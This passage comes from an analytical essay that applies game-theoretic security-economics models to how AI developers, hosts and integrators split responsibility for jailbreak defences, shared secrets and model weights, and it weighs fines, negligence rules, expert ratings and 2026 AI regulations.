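| Finding jailbreaks | Developer, host and integrator | Mostly total effort |
| Keeping a shared key or shared customer records secret | Every company with a copy | Weakest link |
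| Keeping weights secret | Developer and any outside host | Weakest link |
| Limiting what an agent may do | Mainly the integrator | Little sharing |

The main danger is free riding in the first row and a poorly protected partner in the second and third. For example, outsiders reportedly reached Mythos through a vendor. The customer can do little in any row beyond choosing a good password and reporting problems.

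### Fines and due care

In the running example, the developer and the shop each gain 10 if the system works, and a unit of effort costs the developer 1 and the shop 2. Under total effort, the developer stops at 2.30 units (a reliability of 0.90), short of the optimum of 3.00.

Varian shows that a fine can close this gap if it falls on the party with the lowest cost of effort and equals the loss that a failure causes the others (Fact 8). With a fine of 10, a failure costs the developer a total of 20, so the developer adds effort until 20e^(−F) = 1, at 3.00 units. The chance of failure is then 5%, so the expected fine is only 0.50.

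Fining the shop instead would leave reliability at 0.90, because the shop's target would rise from 1.61 units to 2.30, which the developer already supplies. The developer's fine has to grow with the number of shops harmed, so if 1,000 shops rent the model and each loses 10 when it fails, the fine should be 10,000.

Under strict liability, the developer would pay the 10 to the shop as compensation. The shop would then get 10 whether or not the system worked, so it would do no testing. That is harmless here because the shop does no testing at the optimum either. But with compensation of 12, the shop would be better off if the system failed. Varian warns that real failures would also bring many plaintiffs, each seeking as much as possible.

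Strict liability does much more damage when security depends on the weakest link, as it does when both companies hold copies of the same conversations. If the developer must compensate the shop in full, the shop has no reason to protect its copy, which makes the developer's effort useless. The same problem arises in reverse if the shop must compensate the developer. Railway's promise to cover its customers' fraudulent AI charges may have a mild version of this effect, since a customer who expects a refund has less reason to set a spending cap.

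Varian's alternative is a negligence rule (Fact 9). A court sets a level of due care, which in the example is the optimum of 1.90 units for each party. A party that meets that standard owes nothing after a breach, and one that falls short pays the other's loss.

Suppose the developer meets the standard. Without the rule, the shop would choose 1.61 units (a payoff of 4.78) over 1.90 units (4.71). With the rule, choosing 1.61 carries a one-in-five chance of having to pay 10, which cuts the shop's payoff to 2.78, so it meets the standard too. Varian notes that other equilibria remain, but that the legal standard gives both parties an obvious level to settle on. The laboratory groups whose effort collapsed had no comparable standard.

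A negligence rule also works under total effort, but only if the court can tell whether a company took due care. It can easily find out whether a database had a password or whether a vendor canceled a leaked key. It would have more trouble deciding how many hours of jailbreak testing are enough, especially when new attacks appear every month. Due care is therefore probably easier to enforce for system security than for model safeguards.

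### When the developer moves first

Developers usually release a model and describe its safeguards before integrators decide what to add. This order matters because integrators can see what developers have already done.

Under total effort, the developer can predict that the shop will do 1.61 units of testing for its own benefit if the developer does none. The developer's payoff would then be 8.00, compared with 6.70 if it did 2.30 units itself. So it leaves the work to the shop, and reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The developer would do the testing only if the shop's cost were above 3.30 per unit, because the shop would then do too little.

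If the shop moves first, it does nothing, and the developer supplies its usual 2.30 units. Varian concludes that taking turns never improves reliability under total effort and may reduce it (Fact 10). If they do take turns, security is highest when the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio moves first (Fact 11).

By this reasoning, the usual order in AI is wrong, at least where the developer has the higher ratio. But the result holds only if the developer sticks to its first choice. If the developer can add a classifier next week, the shop may wait for it to do so. The shop also can't fully replace the developer's work, because it can't retrain a rented model.

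A milder version of the problem seems likely. Anthropic, for example, left API customers of Opus 4.8 to add their own classifiers against prompt injection, perhaps because of cost or customers' differing needs. An integrator should therefore check which of a developer's published safeguards it will have to supply itself.

Under weakest link, it helps if the firms act in turn. The developer goes first, and because it knows the shop will match its effort up to 1.61 units, it puts in 1.61. The shop sees this and knows that matching it won't be wasted. Only the best of the earlier equilibria remains (Fact 12). A company that shares secrets with its vendors should therefore secure its own copies first and show the vendors evidence that it has, such as an outside audit. Reliability still reaches only 0.80, below the optimum of 0.85, so the due-care standard remains useful.

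### Protecting the system or limiting one's own loss

Varian's players can only protect the shared system or do nothing. *Secure or Insure*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, adds the option of self-insurance, which reduces a company's own loss without making a successful attack less likely, as keeping backups does. The shop could self-insure by deleting old records or putting a spending cap on its key.

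Each company's payoff is

M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs.

M is what the company starts with, p is the chance of an attack and L is the loss. The company chooses its protection, e, and its self-insurance, s, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. H is the joint level of protection, which depends on every company's choice of e.

Suppose each company's expected loss (pL) is $10,000, full protection (b) costs $3,000 and full self-insurance (c) costs $6,000. Under total effort, the protection level H is the average of everyone's protection. With two companies, full protection by one cuts its own expected loss by $5,000, so it is worth buying. With four, it cuts that loss by only $2,500, so nobody buys it. All four then self-insure for $6,000 each, although they could have removed the risk by spending $3,000 each on protection.

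Under weakest link, everyone could again be safe for $3,000 each, but a company that protects itself still loses $10,000 on average if any other company drops out. Self-insurance becomes the better choice once the chance of a dropout exceeds 30%. If each of the other companies has a 1% chance of dropping out, 36 of them are enough to pass that threshold. As Grossklags and colleagues observe, a slight rumor that one player may defect can make a large group give up on protection.

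Under best shot, they find that companies acting at the same time keep switching between protecting and free riding. An arrangement where one company protects and the others do nothing would be stable, as in the earlier best-shot example, but the companies would have to agree on which one protects. Side payments can help a small group agree.

The companies behind a real AI product have different amounts at stake. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) lets costs and losses vary between players. Suppose the shop's ticket vendor expects to lose only $1,000 from a breach. It won't spend $3,000 on protection, so under weakest link the shop's own protection is worthless. The shop could self-insure for $6,000, but it would do better to spend $3,000 on its own protection and pay the vendor slightly more than $2,000 to do the same.

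### The weakest target

Grossklags and colleagues also study what they call the weakest-target game, in which attackers hit only the least protected company and leave the others unharmed. A thief who needs any working API key and steals the easiest one behaves roughly like this.

If the attack on the weakest company always succeeds, no fixed set of choices is stable. The least protected company can avoid the attack by protecting itself slightly more than the next one, which then has the same reason to add protection. In equilibrium, the companies choose their levels of protection at random. If full protection costs $8,000 and self-insurance still costs $6,000, each company's spending and losses together average $6,000, or $60,000 in total for ten companies.

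Companies in ordinary competition buy more protection than a planner would choose, because much of the money goes into being better protected than one another. A planner could do far better by leaving one company unprotected, paying $6,000 to insure it, and having the other nine do almost nothing to protect themselves. Better still, the companies could set up a honeypot, a decoy for attackers that holds nothing valuable.

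This is a reason to be suspicious of a security purchase that mainly diverts attackers to other companies. But the diversion works only if attackers stop after the easiest target. The automated tools that Britain's NCSC described can try every company, and a state that wants a particular developer's weights won't settle for a furniture shop's key.

Self-insurance also fails when the loss falls on people outside the group. If a host's jailbroken model helps someone build a weapon, the victims aren't the host's customers, and no backup or spending cap reduces the harm to them. The host may then have too little reason to spend on either option.

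### Whom the experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 AI risks, run in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could change their answers.

The experts rated each group's responsibility from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. The public and others affected by AI decisions mostly got 2 or 3. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, got comparatively low ratings.

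One of the 24 risks was security vulnerabilities in AI systems, on which 103 of the experts claimed expertise. Some of them rejected the focus on developers. One called it "wrong-headed" because the vulnerability is in the whole system, not the model, and argued that whoever deploys the system has to manage its security. The same expert accepted that a developer offering its own model as a service is also a deployer. Another pointed out that a model processes every prompt the same way, whether it comes from an administrator or a user, so only outside safeguards can help, and those make mistakes too.

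An expert with experience at a deployer similarly argued that responsibility for privacy should fall on the firm that controls how data is handled. The deployer chooses the vendors, decides what data to send them, and sets how long to keep the logs. The developer usually knows little about the users or what they have agreed to.

The dissenters are right about most of the data breaches described earlier. A model developer could not have closed Codeway's public database or Sears's. Their argument is much weaker when a model gives dangerous help, because an integrator can add a filter but can't retrain a model it rents. The survey's definition of a security vulnerability covers both data breaches and attacks that cause unsafe outputs, so experts could agree on all the facts and still give different ratings.

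The ratings also don't show who should do the next piece of work. Saeri and colleagues combined obligation, ability and contribution to the harm in one score, and did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Varian's result for fines depends on who can reduce the risk most cheaply. The low score for infrastructure providers is hard to accept for shared secrets in particular, given what attackers took from Fireworks, Railway and Northflank a year later.

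Saeri and colleagues see a benefit in spreading responsibility, since each organization can add a layer of defense. They also warn that when many organizations share responsibility, they can all fail to take it, which is the free-riding problem again.

### What the rules require

The main AI rules in force or agreed by December 2026 also concentrate on developers.

| Rule | Surrounding system security | Model safeguards |
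|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow practices for protecting unreleased weights | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| EU code of practice | Protect weights and infrastructure against a stated set of attackers | Use safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and retraining |
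| White House accord | Keep models from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally | Monitor capabilities and alignment |

SB 53, in effect since January 2026, lets large developers choose their own measures but requires them to follow what they publish. This resembles a due-care standard that each company writes for itself, so a cautious developer may be held to stricter rules than a careless one.

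The penalties are also very different from Varian's fine. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, while the catastrophes the law addresses start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The penalty is for violations such as failing to publish or report, not for the harm itself. Lawsuits could add to the cost, but a developer can't know in advance by how much.

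Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft while others could still prepare for its effects. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours.

The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models that pose systemic risks, and its security goal has to cover insiders as well as outside attackers. The possible safeguards it lists include filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse. Signers report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. They don't have to meet the security commitment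 for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, which fits the earlier point that secrecy does little good once open models have caught up.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Keeping a model from hacking other systems may require training as well as better containment, which is system security. But Mascellino mentions no promise to protect weights, customer data or keys.

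An earlier voluntary agreement, under President Biden, did commit companies to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for unreleased weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the newer accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside auditors could make this more than self-policing, but the accord creates no legal duty, and the signers still have to agree on common standards.

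For model safeguards, the focus on developers largely fits Fact 8, since developers can usually improve a model at the lowest cost. It doesn't fit the weakest-link tasks, where every company with a copy has to take care. None of the four rules sets a standard for a company that only hosts other developers' models, or for the vendor that stores the furniture shop's tickets. These companies' duties come mainly from contracts and general privacy and security law.

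The shop can write a due-care standard into its contracts. The vendor might agree to delete transcripts after 30 days, cancel exposed keys within an hour, report breaches within a day, and pay the shop's losses if it fails to do any of these. Notion's experience with Fireworks shows that the shop should also check that the vendor keeps such promises. If a large vendor refuses to negotiate with a small shop, the shop can still limit the records and keys it shares.
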